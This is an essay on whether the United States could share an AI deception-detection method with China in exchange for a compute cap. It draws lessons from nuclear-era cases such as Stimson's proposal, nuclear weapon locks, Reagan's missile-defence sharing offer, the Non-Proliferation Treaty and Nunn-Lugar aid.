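| 1. Months 1–3 | A demonstration of the detector | A list of data centres above 10,000 H100s, and reports of serious AI incidents | Chinese testers score the demonstration. American analysts compare the list with satellite images and chip sales | The United States has shown that the detector is possible. China has revealed sites, many of them already known |
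| 2. Months 4–6 | A year-old version of the detector, with its code | The cap, and access for inspectors to count chips at declared sites | Chinese engineers build the detector for their own models. Inspectors count chips and read power meters | The United States has given away an old method. China has lost up to three months of larger training runs and some secrecy |
| 3. Months 7–18 | The current version and its record of failures, held in escrow and released in four quarterly parts | The cap, reruns of randomly chosen jobs, and short-notice inspections | The escrow agent tests the parts before the stage begins. Inspectors certify the cap each quarter | The United States can't recover the parts already released. China loses any later parts that the agent can no longer release |
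| 4. From month 19 | Quarterly updates for new models, and visits by engineers | The cap, renewed each quarter, with incident reports from both countries | The stage 3 checks continue. Both countries release their reports simultaneously | The United States loses the cap. China loses future updates but keeps the detector |

Satellites, chip counts and power meters would be enough for the first six months. Chinese laboratories would also have some protection from month 4, when they would receive the old version. Scher and colleagues likewise suggest starting with transparency and building up to their full agreement. Stage 3 depends on reruns that may not be ready by month 7. If they aren't, China would have to accept more inspectors or switch off some of its chips, and it might reasonably prefer to stay in stage 2.

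If China values the current version at 4 and loses 3 by staying under the cap for a year, then in each quarter of stage 3 it loses 0.75 and gains a part worth 1. The agent releases that part as soon as the inspectors sign the certificate, so the United States can't benefit from China's restraint and then withhold the part. If China lifts the cap after six months, the agent returns the remaining two parts to the United States. This works only if China can't work out the later parts from the early ones, so the agent should release the main idea last.

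China could then leave in month 19 with the whole detector. It will stay in the exchange only if each update is worth more to it than the 0.75 it loses from another quarter under the cap. This is the weakest point in the plan, because Chinese engineers who understand the method can adapt it to new models themselves. If an update is worth only 0.5, the United States would have to loosen the cap or add other methods as its laboratories discover them.

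The terms should also say what happens after a small breach. Under Stafford and Trager's grim trigger, a chip register that arrived a week late would restart the race permanently. The terms could instead delay that quarter's part of the detector until the register arrived. Urgent fixes should stay outside the schedule, so that American researchers can warn China of a dangerous fault the day they find it.

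## Nuclear rivals: protective knowledge given, refused and offered

American officials argued about what to tell a nuclear rival, and what to ask for in return, before the first atomic bomb existed. They have since faced the same questions about missile defences and about locks that prevent unauthorised detonation. The locks are the closest match for the deception detector, because they make a rival's weapons safer without making them more powerful.

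### Stimson's quid pro quo

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, oversaw the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb. On 31 December 1944 he told President Roosevelt that the Soviet Union was spying on the project. Bernstein (1975), in *Roosevelt, Truman, and the Atomic Bomb, 1941-1945*, quotes Stimson's diary entry, in which he wrote that the United States should not confide in Moscow until it could get "a real quid pro quo from our frankness". Roosevelt said he thought he agreed, but the two men did not settle on what to ask for in return. Bernstein speculates that Roosevelt might eventually have asked for concessions in Eastern Europe, but admits that the evidence is thin.

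An American threat to keep bomb-building knowledge secret would have been believable, because sharing it would have made the Soviet Union much stronger without protecting any Americans. Stalin therefore had no reason to expect it for free.

But the secret was already getting out. Stimson thought the spies had not yet learned anything important, but the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who had joined the project's laboratory at Los Alamos that August, had been passing information to Moscow since 1941. Official secrecy also made a trade awkward. Bernstein points out that the Soviets couldn't ask about the bomb without admitting to espionage, and Roosevelt couldn't offer to share a project he hadn't acknowledged. When Roosevelt met Stalin at Yalta in February 1945, two months before he died, he brought up neither the bomb nor the loan Moscow wanted.

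The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had already urged Roosevelt to take the opposite course. In August 1944 he told the president that the Soviets could build a bomb by themselves, and that only an early approach to them could prevent an arms race. Bohr left believing he had persuaded Roosevelt. The next month Roosevelt and Churchill agreed to keep the bomb project secret from the Soviet Union and to have Bohr watched in case he leaked anything.

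In July 1945, at the Potsdam conference in Germany, Stimson gave President Truman an unofficial paper. *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson)* argued that no world organisation could control atomic energy if a secret police force governed one of its leading members. Stimson wanted to explore how the American head start in atomic energy and the Soviet wish to take part could move Stalin towards the free speech that the Soviet constitution promised on paper. Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, agreed with Stimson's analysis but doubted that anything would change the Soviet system. Truman read the paper and said he agreed with it.

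Seven weeks later Stimson had changed his mind. In the covering letter to his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* (1945), dated 11 September, he wrote that the bomb could not serve as a "direct lever" for changing the Soviet Union from within, because Moscow would resent the demand so much that change would become less likely. In the memorandum itself he wrote that a man becomes trustworthy only if others trust him, and that negotiating with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip" would deepen Soviet suspicion and speed up Soviet work on a bomb. He expected that work to take between four and twenty years, but thought the exact date mattered much less than whether the Soviets were willing partners when they succeeded.

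Stimson still wanted something in return for sharing. He suggested that the United States stop improving and making bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would also impound its existing bombs, provided that all three governments agreed never to use one without the others' consent. The three could then exchange what they learned about commercial and humanitarian uses of atomic energy. He had given up asking the Soviet Union to change its political system, and instead asked for restraint in developing and using atomic weapons, which would also bind the United States.

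A compute cap on both countries would resemble Stimson's September proposal. A cap on China alone would be harder to defend on his reasoning, and demanding political reform in exchange for the detector would repeat the idea he had abandoned.

### What the cabinet decided

Truman put the question to his cabinet on 21 September, Stimson's last day in office. According to the notes in the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson said the United States had no secret to give away, because "the secret will give itself away". Six of those present agreed with him outright. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, asked whether the country should "give everything and receive nothing", and two others also wanted to keep the secret. Julius Krug agreed with Stimson but wanted to wait six months before deciding.

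Truman reminded them that they were discussing an exchange of scientific knowledge and had no plan to give away industrial methods. But a report from New York, published in New Zealand as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret*, told the public that Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace had proposed revealing the secret of the bomb to Russia. An American president who offered China a deception detector could expect similar headlines, even if the offer included nothing that makes a model more capable.

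Stimson's successor, Robert Patterson, supported the plan, but Secretary of State James Byrnes didn't. According to State Department minutes from October, Byrnes had begged Stimson not to recommend that the president even raise the subject of international consultation. Later that month, according to department notes, Byrnes said that any cooperation depended on free inspection at all times. He pointed out that American representatives could hardly move around Romania and Bulgaria, and he expected the Soviet Union to be worse.

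The United States never made the direct approach that Stimson recommended. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to the United Nations. Under the plan, an international authority would own or control all dangerous nuclear work, the United States would give up its bombs once the controls were operating, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and the controls settled afterwards. The talks failed because each country wanted the other to take the first irreversible step.

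The Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949, nearly four years after Stimson's memorandum. By withholding the secret, the United States had kept its monopoly for a few years but had not traded it for any Soviet concession. But Stimson's approach might have failed too. In August 1945, three weeks before the memorandum, Stalin had set up a special committee to build the bomb, and he might have taken whatever the Americans offered and continued the work.

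Moscow later refused to share the same knowledge with Beijing. Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, recounts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation* (2026) that Nikita Khrushchev promised to help China build a bomb, but the help ended in the late 1950s when the two countries fell out. China tested its own bomb in October 1964 and a hydrogen bomb less than three years later. Hecker thinks the Chinese programme did better than it would have if it had kept relying on the Soviets. That is hard to prove, since the Soviets had already helped a good deal before they left. Still, China's quick progress suggests that cutting off a capable rival may not delay it for long.

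### Four decisions about nuclear locks

The atomic secret was worth withholding because it was so useful for making weapons. The locks on nuclear weapons, known as permissive action links (PALs), are a better test of what governments do with knowledge that mainly protects. In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), George Washington University political scientist Jeffrey Ding used archives and 20 interviews to study four American decisions about sharing PALs and similar technology.

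| Country and period | Knowledge at stake | What Washington asked for | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union, 1962–63 | The existence and basic idea of PALs | Apparently nothing binding | American officials and scientists told Moscow |
| China, 1990s | Advanced PALs | No known price | The United States withheld them |
| Pakistan, after 1998 | Advanced PALs | No known price | The United States withheld them but gave other help with security |
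| Russia, 1994–2007 | Complex techniques for keeping warheads safe and secure | Participation in a technical exchange | The two countries' laboratories worked together |

The first PALs were little more than combination locks. Engineers built later ones deep inside the weapon, so that a thief couldn't easily bypass them, and designed some to disable the weapon after too many wrong codes. Americans could explain the basic idea in a speech, but to help another country build an advanced PAL, they might have had to discuss how the warhead around it worked.

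### Telling Moscow about PALs

President Kennedy ordered permissive action links (PALs) for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. Allied forces were operating some of the aircraft and missiles that would carry those weapons, and a visiting congressional committee had found the weapons poorly guarded. In December, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the new locks in a public speech intended partly for the Soviets. American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues.

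Washington told Moscow about the locks only about six months after ordering them. It had good reason to hurry, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans. Telling Moscow that such locks existed gave the Soviet military almost nothing it could use against the United States. In the earlier test's terms, *dH* was large and *c* was close to zero, so a threat to withhold the idea would not have been credible, and there is no sign that the Kennedy administration considered making one.

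McNaughton's speech would have ruled out a later trade in any case, because anyone could read it. The administration may have benefited from the Soviets knowing about the locks even if Moscow never copied them. Soviet leaders worried about West German soldiers getting control of nuclear weapons, and PALs made that less likely. An American company that explains how it stops its own models from escaping could reassure Beijing in the same way.

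The Soviet Union later fitted its own coded locks to its nuclear weapons. It is hard to say how much the Americans contributed to this, since Soviet leaders were at least as anxious as American leaders to keep their officers from using the weapons without orders. If the Soviet Union would have built the locks anyway, the speech may only have saved it some time.

### Why China and Pakistan did not get advanced PALs

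American and Chinese nuclear scientists had been in contact for well over a decade before the question of PALs came up in the 1990s. Hecker describes a visit to Los Alamos in July 1978 by 12 Chinese scientists, whom the laboratory kept away from classified work. In January 1979, at a banquet in Washington, the laboratory's director, Harold Agnew, told a physicist he knew as K.C. Wang that he was interested in "defense science". Agnew did not know that Wang had led the experimental work on China's first bomb. After leaving Los Alamos, Agnew visited China in 1980 and agreed to return only if he could see the nuclear test site at Lop Nur. He became the first Westerner to go there. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home pieces of rock, which he gave to Los Alamos to analyse.

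Agnew had also helped persuade Washington to adopt PALs. He believed that any country with nuclear weapons should get help in preventing their unauthorised use, and he was still arguing this in 2007, when The New York Times asked him about Pakistan.

American and Chinese laboratories began a formal exchange in the mid-1990s, on subjects such as protecting nuclear material and verifying arms control. The exchange excluded advanced PALs because American officials feared that explaining them would teach China about the design of American warheads, and because accusations of Chinese espionage made any nuclear cooperation politically dangerous. It ended in 1999, when a congressional committee published the Cox Report, which accused China of stealing American warhead designs.

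Hecker thinks that Americans exaggerate how much China gained by theft, and credits cooperation with improving how China secures and accounts for its nuclear materials. He took part in this work, so he has some reason to think well of it. He also notes that China is becoming a near-equal of the United States and Russia in nuclear weapons. A member of Congress could easily conclude that lessons in guarding nuclear material made China's arsenal stronger, though its growth doesn't show that.

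Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. It was hardly an American rival in the way China was, but American officials worried that it might go to war with India and, after September 2001, that terrorists might steal one of its weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty made it legally difficult to help, because it does not recognise Pakistan as a nuclear-weapon state and forbids members to help such countries make nuclear weapons. Some officials also feared that Pakistan would keep more weapons assembled and ready to use once it had good locks, an example of risk compensation. Pakistani officers suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their weapons.

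By 2007 the United States had spent almost $100 million on other help for Pakistan, including training and equipment for guarding nuclear sites, according to The New York Times. This help avoided most of the problems with PALs, because a fence or a detector at the gate reveals nothing about a warhead. Pakistan says it has since developed coded controls of its own.

### Whether the refusals were leverage

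The public record contains no American offer to give China or Pakistan PALs in return for concessions. Washington would have made such an offer if it had been using PALs as leverage. The reasons officials gave for withholding them applied whatever the other side offered. For example, a Chinese promise to build fewer missiles would not have kept American warhead designs secret or protected the administration from Congress.

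The Pakistani case is especially informative because the United States was bargaining with Pakistan at the time. It imposed sanctions after the 1998 tests and offered to lift them in return for several things, including Pakistan's signature on a treaty banning all nuclear tests. As far as anyone outside government can tell, American negotiators did not also offer PALs.

Governments keep many nuclear documents secret, and an official who hinted at a deal over dinner might never have written it down. Former officials may also prefer to remember being careful rather than bargaining with safety. But leverage only works if the other side knows about it, so Chinese or Pakistani officials should have had some reason to mention any such attempt by now.

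These refusals are therefore weak evidence about whether a threat to withhold protective knowledge would succeed. They do show that a government can be willing to withhold it even when an accident could be catastrophic. A threat to withhold an American alignment method may likewise be believable if officials fear that explaining it would expose other secrets. As with PALs, though, that fear could also stop them from handing over the method after China had accepted their terms.

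### Sharing complex techniques with Russia

The United States was much more open with Russia after the Soviet Union collapsed. Russia had thousands of warheads and too little money to look after them, and the Nunn-Lugar program was already paying to secure and dismantle Soviet weapons. In December 1994 the two governments signed an agreement to exchange technical information about the safety and security of warheads. Over the next 13 years their laboratories shared techniques much more complicated than the idea of a lock.

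The Americans and Russians both worked under rules about what they could discuss. They exchanged procedures and general methods more readily than weapon designs, which reduced the risk of accidentally revealing secrets. Russia already knew how to build advanced nuclear weapons, so American laboratories risked less by talking to Russians than to Chinese or Pakistani engineers.

Ding's explanation is that a government can pass on a simple safety technology just by mentioning it, while a complex one requires engineers to work closely together and trust each other. American and Russian weapons scientists had built more of that trust, partly through a joint experiment in 1988 in which each side measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site.

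The deception detector is closer to an advanced PAL than to the idea of a lock, because Chinese engineers would need help adapting it to their own models. RAND concludes from the history of PALs that contact between experts now may decide whether their governments can cooperate later. If so, Washington would take a risk by cutting off technical contacts to strengthen its negotiating position, because too few engineers on the two sides might then know each other well enough to carry out a deal.

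However, good contacts don't guarantee cooperation. China and the United States opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, says strategic competition has since derailed official cooperation on the subject. Experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026, but they couldn't commit their governments to anything.

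### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research programme on ways to shoot down ballistic missiles, including from space. The Soviet Union feared that a country with a working shield could attack without worrying much about retaliation. Reagan answered that he would share the shield.

The terms became more specific in 1986. Under draft American proposals in the State Department's *Editorial Note* for that June, each side would share its defensive system once both had witnessed tests showing that it worked. Neither would deploy a system until they had agreed to reduce their ballistic missiles, and deployment would then proceed in step with the reductions. Eventually the United States would share the technology with all responsible nations.

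Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, met in Reykjavik on 11 and 12 October. In his televised account of the summit, published by RRCHNM, a history centre at George Mason University, Reagan said he had offered to sign a treaty letting Soviet observers watch American tests of missile defences. If the defences proved practical, both countries would eliminate their offensive missiles, "and then we would share the benefits of advanced defenses".

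The United States would share the most ambitious protective technology it had ever tried to build if the Soviet Union scrapped the missiles on which its security depended and accepted American testing in the meantime.

According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* for the first afternoon, Gorbachev told Reagan that he couldn't take the idea of sharing SDI seriously. He said that the United States would not share oil-drilling equipment, automated machine tools or even dairy machinery with the Soviet Union, and that sharing SDI would amount to a second American revolution. Reagan replied that he would have rejected the programme himself if he had thought it could not be shared.

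Reagan seems to have been sincere, but Gorbachev had good reasons to doubt him. The technology didn't exist yet, so Gorbachev would have had to trust future presidents to share it. In the version Reagan gave on television, both countries would scrap their missiles before the United States began sharing. Suppose the Soviet Union would gain 4 if both countries scrapped their missiles and both had a shield, but would lose 20 if it scrapped its missiles and only the United States had a shield. If *q* is the probability it assigned to the United States sharing, it should accept only if *4q > 20(1 − q)*, which requires *q* to be above 20/24, or about 83%. Gorbachev's remark about dairy machinery suggests that he thought the probability was much lower.

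The June draft would have reduced this risk by tying deployment to missile cuts, although the Soviets would still have had to trust the Americans to explain how their system worked. Sharing missile defence also gives a rival a large advantage. Some weapons that can hit a missile in flight can also hit a satellite, and an enemy who understands a shield in detail is better placed to get through it. An American government would therefore have had strong reasons to break its promise once the Soviets had made their concession.

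### How the Reykjavik talks broke down

The leaders came surprisingly close to an agreement, but the last American offer, recorded in the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 250*, committed neither country to share anything. Both would stay in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences, for another ten years. They would halve their strategic offensive arms in the first five years and eliminate their remaining offensive ballistic missiles in the next five. After that, either side could deploy defences.

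The National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986), the Soviet record of that session, shows Reagan reading out the offer and Gorbachev asking why it doesn't confine testing to laboratories. Gorbachev insisted on that limit and Reagan refused it, so they left without a deal. If Gorbachev had believed the promise to share, American tests in space would have alarmed him less, because they would have improved a shield that his own country would get. He didn't believe it, so he tried to hold back the American programme.

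According to the History News Network, a Soviet negotiator told the American official Paul Nitze that the American proposals would need "an exceptional level of trust". By 30 October, it reports, Gorbachev had largely accepted Reagan's position on SDI research. This came too late, because the Iran-Contra scandal was about to weaken Reagan and remove some of the aides who had supported him.

Reagan might also have struggled to deliver what he had offered. He proposed eliminating ballistic missiles without first consulting key agencies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Iceland Offer Seen Leaving U.S. Vulnerable*, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff later criticised the proposal in a report to Congress. His advisers also disagreed about SDI. In the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Planning Group Meeting*, one participant warns against bargaining over how much of SDI to give up,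 because even signalling that a trade was possible would create "a real problem". George Shultz, the Secretary of State, replies that Reagan has already offered Gorbachev seven years without deployment. Reagan then repeats his argument that everyone should benefit from the programme.

China could answer an American offer of alignment knowledge much as Gorbachev answered Reagan. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask why a country that restricts chip sales to China, and whose leading AI companies won't sell an ordinary chatbot subscription there, would share its best safety research. The United States could make the offer more credible by delivering a useful method before asking for anything large. It could also start with knowledge that already exists, which Reagan could not do.

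### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

None of these episodes tested the bargain at the centre of this debate, in which a leader offers purely protective knowledge and asks for restraint in return. Stimson and Reagan both wanted concessions, but the knowledge they proposed to share had great military value. In the PAL cases, American officials seem to have asked for little or nothing. These cases are too few, and too many documents are still secret, for anyone to estimate how often such a bargain would succeed.

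PALs also solved an easier problem than alignment. A PAL guards a weapon that otherwise works as its designers intended, and engineers can attack a sample lock until they are confident it holds. An alignment method has to work on a system whose behaviour is itself in doubt, and a detector that passes every test may still miss a kind of lie nobody thought of. China would therefore have more reason to question what it was getting, and American officials would find it harder to estimate how much safer the method would make them.

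A permissive action link (PAL) locks a nuclear weapon without making its explosion bigger, but some alignment methods make a model much more useful. The PAL comparison therefore fits best for things like incident procedures or a detector that does little to improve a model's capabilities. For training methods, Stimson's dilemma is probably the better guide, because the same knowledge could help a rival catch up.

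In the nuclear cases the government also controlled the knowledge. Kennedy's officials could tell Moscow about PALs without a company's permission, and no one would have presented a warhead design at a conference. PALs could also stay useful for decades, while a detector may need rebuilding for every new model. Washington could debate sharing PALs with China throughout the 1990s without the technology going out of date. A similar debate about an alignment method might outlast the models the method was meant to protect.

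## When protection was traded for concessions: treaties, reactors and viruses

Governments have often attached conditions to protective help, though American officials never set any for nuclear locks. In the 1990s Western countries paid to guard Russian weapons sites and to repair Soviet-designed reactors, and asked for access or closure dates in return. These bargains resemble trading a deception detector for a compute cap, because a stolen warhead or a second Chernobyl would have hurt the donors too. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), nuclear powers had already promised civilian technology to countries that gave up the bomb. Indonesia reversed the usual roles in 2007, when it withheld samples of a deadly flu virus from richer countries that could make vaccines.

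### How civilian nuclear help entered the treaty

Under the first American and Soviet drafts of the NPT, in 1965, other countries would give up nuclear weapons and get almost nothing on nuclear energy. In *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968*, Timerbaev (1999), one of the Soviet negotiators in Geneva, describes how this changed.

In August 1967 the superpowers added a paragraph protecting every member's right to develop nuclear energy. Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, wanted a legal duty to help, arguing that countries that gave up their own experiments should benefit from other countries' experiments. Italy went further and proposed that the nuclear powers regularly hand over some of their fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that fuels reactors and bombs.

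Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union liked these ideas, but both wanted other countries to sign the treaty. They accepted part of the Mexican proposal in January 1968 and made further changes before the UN General Assembly approved the treaty that June. In the final Article IV, all members "undertake to facilitate" the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. According to Timerbaev, Glenn Seaborg, who ran the US Atomic Energy Commission, thought the "ransom" had got somewhat "out of control".

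The concession in Article IV is the "fullest possible" exchange of peaceful nuclear technology, but the article sets no amounts or dates and names no supplier. New Paradigms Forum's *NPT Article IV* presents the narrow reading, that "fullest possible" implies limits and no member has to help any particular country. Some developing countries argued that the ban on spreading weapons should not limit what they received, because the paragraph on exchange, unlike the one on rights, doesn't mention the ban, but suppliers rejected this.

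The treaty also promised cheap nuclear explosions, which engineers in the 1960s hoped to use for digging canals. Under Article V, the nuclear powers would provide them at a price that excluded research costs. No country ever officially asked for one. The United States dropped its programme in 1973, and the Soviet Union stopped in 1988 after 124 explosions. Negotiators fought over this benefit in 1968, but it turned out to be worthless. The same could happen to an alignment method that suits only one kind of model.

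In return, non-nuclear countries had to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. West Germany, Japan and others complained that this would put their industries at a disadvantage against American ones. President Johnson answered in December 1967 by offering to open American civilian nuclear sites to the same inspectors. The offer involved little sacrifice, and the agency could afford to inspect only a few of the sites, but the offer removed a respectable excuse for refusing inspections. The Soviet Union didn't follow until 1985.

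### Whether the treaty was a bargain

The political scientist Dane Swango doubts that the NPT was a trade of technology for restraint. Stafford and Trager, who use the treaty as the historical case for their model, report his arguments that the United States did not commit itself to helping countries that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it was willing to share technology with some that stayed out of the treaty. In his 2009 dissertation, Swango argued that the superpowers mainly wanted to stop West Germany and India, and that a treaty for everyone gave them an "egalitarian façade". Miller (2015), in *Nuclear Dominoes, US Nonproliferation Policy, and the NPT*, quotes this argument but puts more weight on China's nuclear test in 1964, which made American officials fear that each new nuclear power would lead to others.

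Stafford and Trager reply that the promise of civilian help was essential to getting other countries to accept the treaty, whatever Washington intended. Timerbaev's account mostly supports them, because the promise appeared only after non-nuclear countries demanded it and grew when they demanded more. His account also fits Swango's view that the superpowers gave as little as they could. Countries can easily disagree about what they have traded, especially when a treaty uses a phrase as vague as "fullest possible".

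These countries also got more than civilian technology. West Germany and Japan had American military protection, and every member gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build bombs. It's therefore hard to say how many countries would have refused to sign without Article IV. India, one of Swango's two targets, refused to sign even with Article IV.

Conditional help also works only if suppliers turn away countries that reject the condition, and for a long time nuclear suppliers didn't. The treaty required inspections of whatever a supplier exported, but not of the buyer's other nuclear activities, so India, Pakistan and Israel could stay outside the treaty and still import nuclear equipment. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes.

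In 1978, the United States began requiring customers to open all their nuclear activities to inspection. The main suppliers did not all agree to this rule until 1992–93, more than twenty years after the treaty came into force, and they made an exception for India in 2008. A Chinese laboratory that expected similar exceptions would have little reason to accept a compute cap in exchange for American safety methods.

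Most members have kept their side of the bargain. About 190 countries belong to the treaty, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. But Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while it was a member, and North Korea joined, built up its nuclear industry and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The treaty's five nuclear powers have a worse record on their promise to negotiate disarmament, and all of them still have their arsenals.

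### Whether civilian help spread the bomb

Critics of the NPT worry that helping countries develop civilian nuclear power, in return for their forgoing nuclear weapons, makes those weapons easier to build. A country that learns to run reactors trains physicists and produces plutonium, both of which it could use for a bomb. Several studies have tested this, with conflicting results.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements between pairs of countries from 1950 to 2000. Countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed in building a bomb, particularly if they faced a security threat. Fuhrmann concludes that even training scientists raises the risk. But Stafford and Trager note that the study also found that NPT members were less likely to start a weapons programme.

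Kroenig (2009), in *Importing the Bomb*, found that sensitive transfers, the materials and technology that help most directly with a weapon, were an important cause of proliferation. Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow (2014) linked the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical aid on the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enriching uranium and extracting plutonium, to the pursuit of weapons. This finding is the most awkward for the NPT, because the agency that checks for weapons programmes was also providing the aid.

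Gibbons (2019) argues in *Supply to Deny* that these studies miss an important benefit. After India's 1974 nuclear explosion, most major suppliers would help only countries that joined non-proliferation agreements, and her case studies show that the prospect of nuclear technology persuaded some governments to join. Comparing countries that received assistance with those that didn't can easily miss this effect if the promise of assistance led both groups to join.

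Nicholas Miller found less reason to blame nuclear energy for proliferation. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), he found that countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons, or to succeed if they did. He argues that an energy programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but politically harder, because foreign intelligence agencies can watch the reactors and the purchases from abroad, and a country that depends on foreign nuclear suppliers has more to lose from sanctions.

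The studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of assistance, and a power reactor under inspection is much less useful to a bomb-maker than a plant for extracting plutonium. Governments that already want a bomb also have a reason to seek civilian help, and statistical controls can't fully separate their intentions from the effect of the help. Timing may also matter. Kim (2018) argues in *Curbing Nuclear Latency* that assistance was linked to weapons only in the first half of the nuclear era, before suppliers agreed on export controls in the mid-1970s.

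Help was probably most dangerous when it was close to weapons technology and suppliers attached few conditions. For AI, this is one more reason to share incident procedures before training methods. Miller's argument also suggests an advantage to sending engineers with a method, because they would see some of how the recipient used it.

### Paying for access to Russian weapons sites

After the Soviet collapse, the United States feared that thieves or unpaid staff would sell Russian nuclear material. The Nunn-Lugar programme and related projects paid for fences, cameras and alarms. They also paid weapons scientists to do peaceful research and helped Russia destroy 463 submarines, bombers and missiles, according to Congress's audit agency, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

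American officials wanted access to the sites in return for the security work. They needed to confirm what a building contained, design a suitable system and, before paying, check that the Russians had installed it. Access was partly a safeguard against wasting money, but it also let the United States see places that the Soviet Union had kept secret for decades. Some Russian officials saw this access as what they were really giving in exchange for the help.

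GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2003) gives figures for what this had achieved after ten years and $1.8 billion in security aid.

| Russian sites | Security work by early 2003 | American access |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian and naval fuel buildings | Finished at 85 of 110 | Work nearly complete |
| Buildings in the nuclear weapons complex | Finished at 14 of 133 | Russia kept 74% closed |
| Navy warhead sites | Improvements at 33 of 36 | Good, after the navy asked for help |
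| Defence Ministry warhead stores, at 52 locations | About a third of 123 kilometres of fencing in place, according to the ministry | Russia refused access to the stores |
| Biological sites with joint research | Improvements at 2 of 49 | Russia closed many sites |
| Nerve agent stores | Work under way at 2 of 5 | Good at the two sites |

The weapons complex held most of Russia's estimated 600 tonnes of weapons-usable material. American upgrades had helped protect about 228 tonnes across the country, leaving 372 tonnes without them. The two governments signed an access agreement in September 2001, but it opened none of the closed sites where work was waiting to start. Russia's atomic energy ministry used the agreement's terms to keep GAO auditors out of two sites.

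Parts of the Russian state responded very differently to the same American offer. The navy wanted help and opened its sites. The chemical weapons stores were also fairly easy to enter, because Russia had declared its stockpile and already admitted international inspectors. But the health ministry refused access to five biological sites because, according to American officials, it feared that taking part would amount to admitting they had belonged to the Soviet biological weapons programme.

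More money would probably not have removed that fear. A Chinese laboratory might likewise welcome an American detector for its commercial models but refuse to show inspectors the records of how it had used earlier models, if those records were embarrassing. American negotiators could get further by first agreeing that an honest admission would bring no punishment.

### What the United States did when Russia refused

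The United States withheld upgrades from buildings it could not enter but continued the wider programme. The Energy Department moved money to transport security, new regulations and the upkeep of installed equipment. This was sensible, since the equipment needed maintenance to keep working, but it also meant that a ministry could refuse access to its most sensitive buildings and still get help elsewhere. Russia also sometimes failed to pay its share. It didn't provide an agreed $275 million for a storage site at Mayak, according to GAO, and the United States planned to spend $385 million on a smaller version.

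Congress had tried to give the programme firmer conditions by requiring the president to certify each year that Russia was committed to obeying its arms control agreements. In 2002 the Bush administration declined to do so because of doubts about Russian chemical and biological weapons, and it suspended new Nunn-Lugar work from January to August. Congress then let the president waive the condition, because Washington wanted Russian weapons guarded more than it wanted to go on punishing Moscow.

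American officials also worried that better security at sites with deployed warheads might make Russian forces more capable, so new guidelines in January 2003 mostly barred help for those sites. As a result, the Energy Department had to stop further work at many naval sites, where it had been getting its best cooperation.

The United States eventually achieved more by being patient. Presidents Bush and Putin agreed in 2005 to speed up the work, and by 2007 the United States had improved security at 62 warhead sites and planned to help at another 35, according to GAO. Russia still refused access to two sites with vast amounts of nuclear material. The total for secured buildings also somewhat overstated progress. *Nuclear Nonproliferation*, GAO's report on the 2007 audit, notes that the Energy Department counted a building as secure after limited upgrades, even if it planned more.

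Russia ended most of the joint work in December 2014, after its annexation of Crimea wrecked relations with the United States. Russia kept the fences, cameras and training even though the Americans lost their access.

### Reactor repairs with closure dates

The 1986 Chernobyl disaster spread radioactive material across Europe, so Western governments had a direct interest in the safety of Soviet-designed reactors. Nuclear operators worldwide founded an association in 1989 and shared some safety lessons through it without conditions. Western governments also offered grants for equipment at the most worrying plants, and from 1993 the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development managed a fund for these grants.

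Repairs make a reactor safer each day it runs, but its owner may then run it for longer, a problem known as risk compensation. The donors therefore limited the grants to short-term improvements and asked for promises to close the reactors.

| Plant | Grant | Original promise | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kozloduy, Bulgaria | About 24 million ecus (the euro's predecessor), 1993 | Close units 1 and 2 in 1997, and units 3 and 4 by the end of 1998, if other power was available | Units 1 and 2 closed at the end of 2002, and units 3 and 4 at the end of 2006 |
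| Ignalina, Lithuania | About 33 million ecus, 1994 | Close each reactor when its fuel channels needed replacing | Unit 1 closed at the end of 2004, and unit 2 at the end of 2009 |
| Chernobyl, Ukraine | About 118 million ecus, 1996 | Close the plant by 2000, under a 1995 agreement | Unit 1 closed in 1996 and unit 3, the last one running, on 15 December 2000 |

Bulgaria closed the first two reactors about five years late and the others about eight years late, which added more than 25 reactor-years of operation. The condition about alternative power allowed the delay, because Kozloduy produced more than a third of the country's electricity and nobody had built a replacement. The donors could not realistically remove the new equipment once it was installed.

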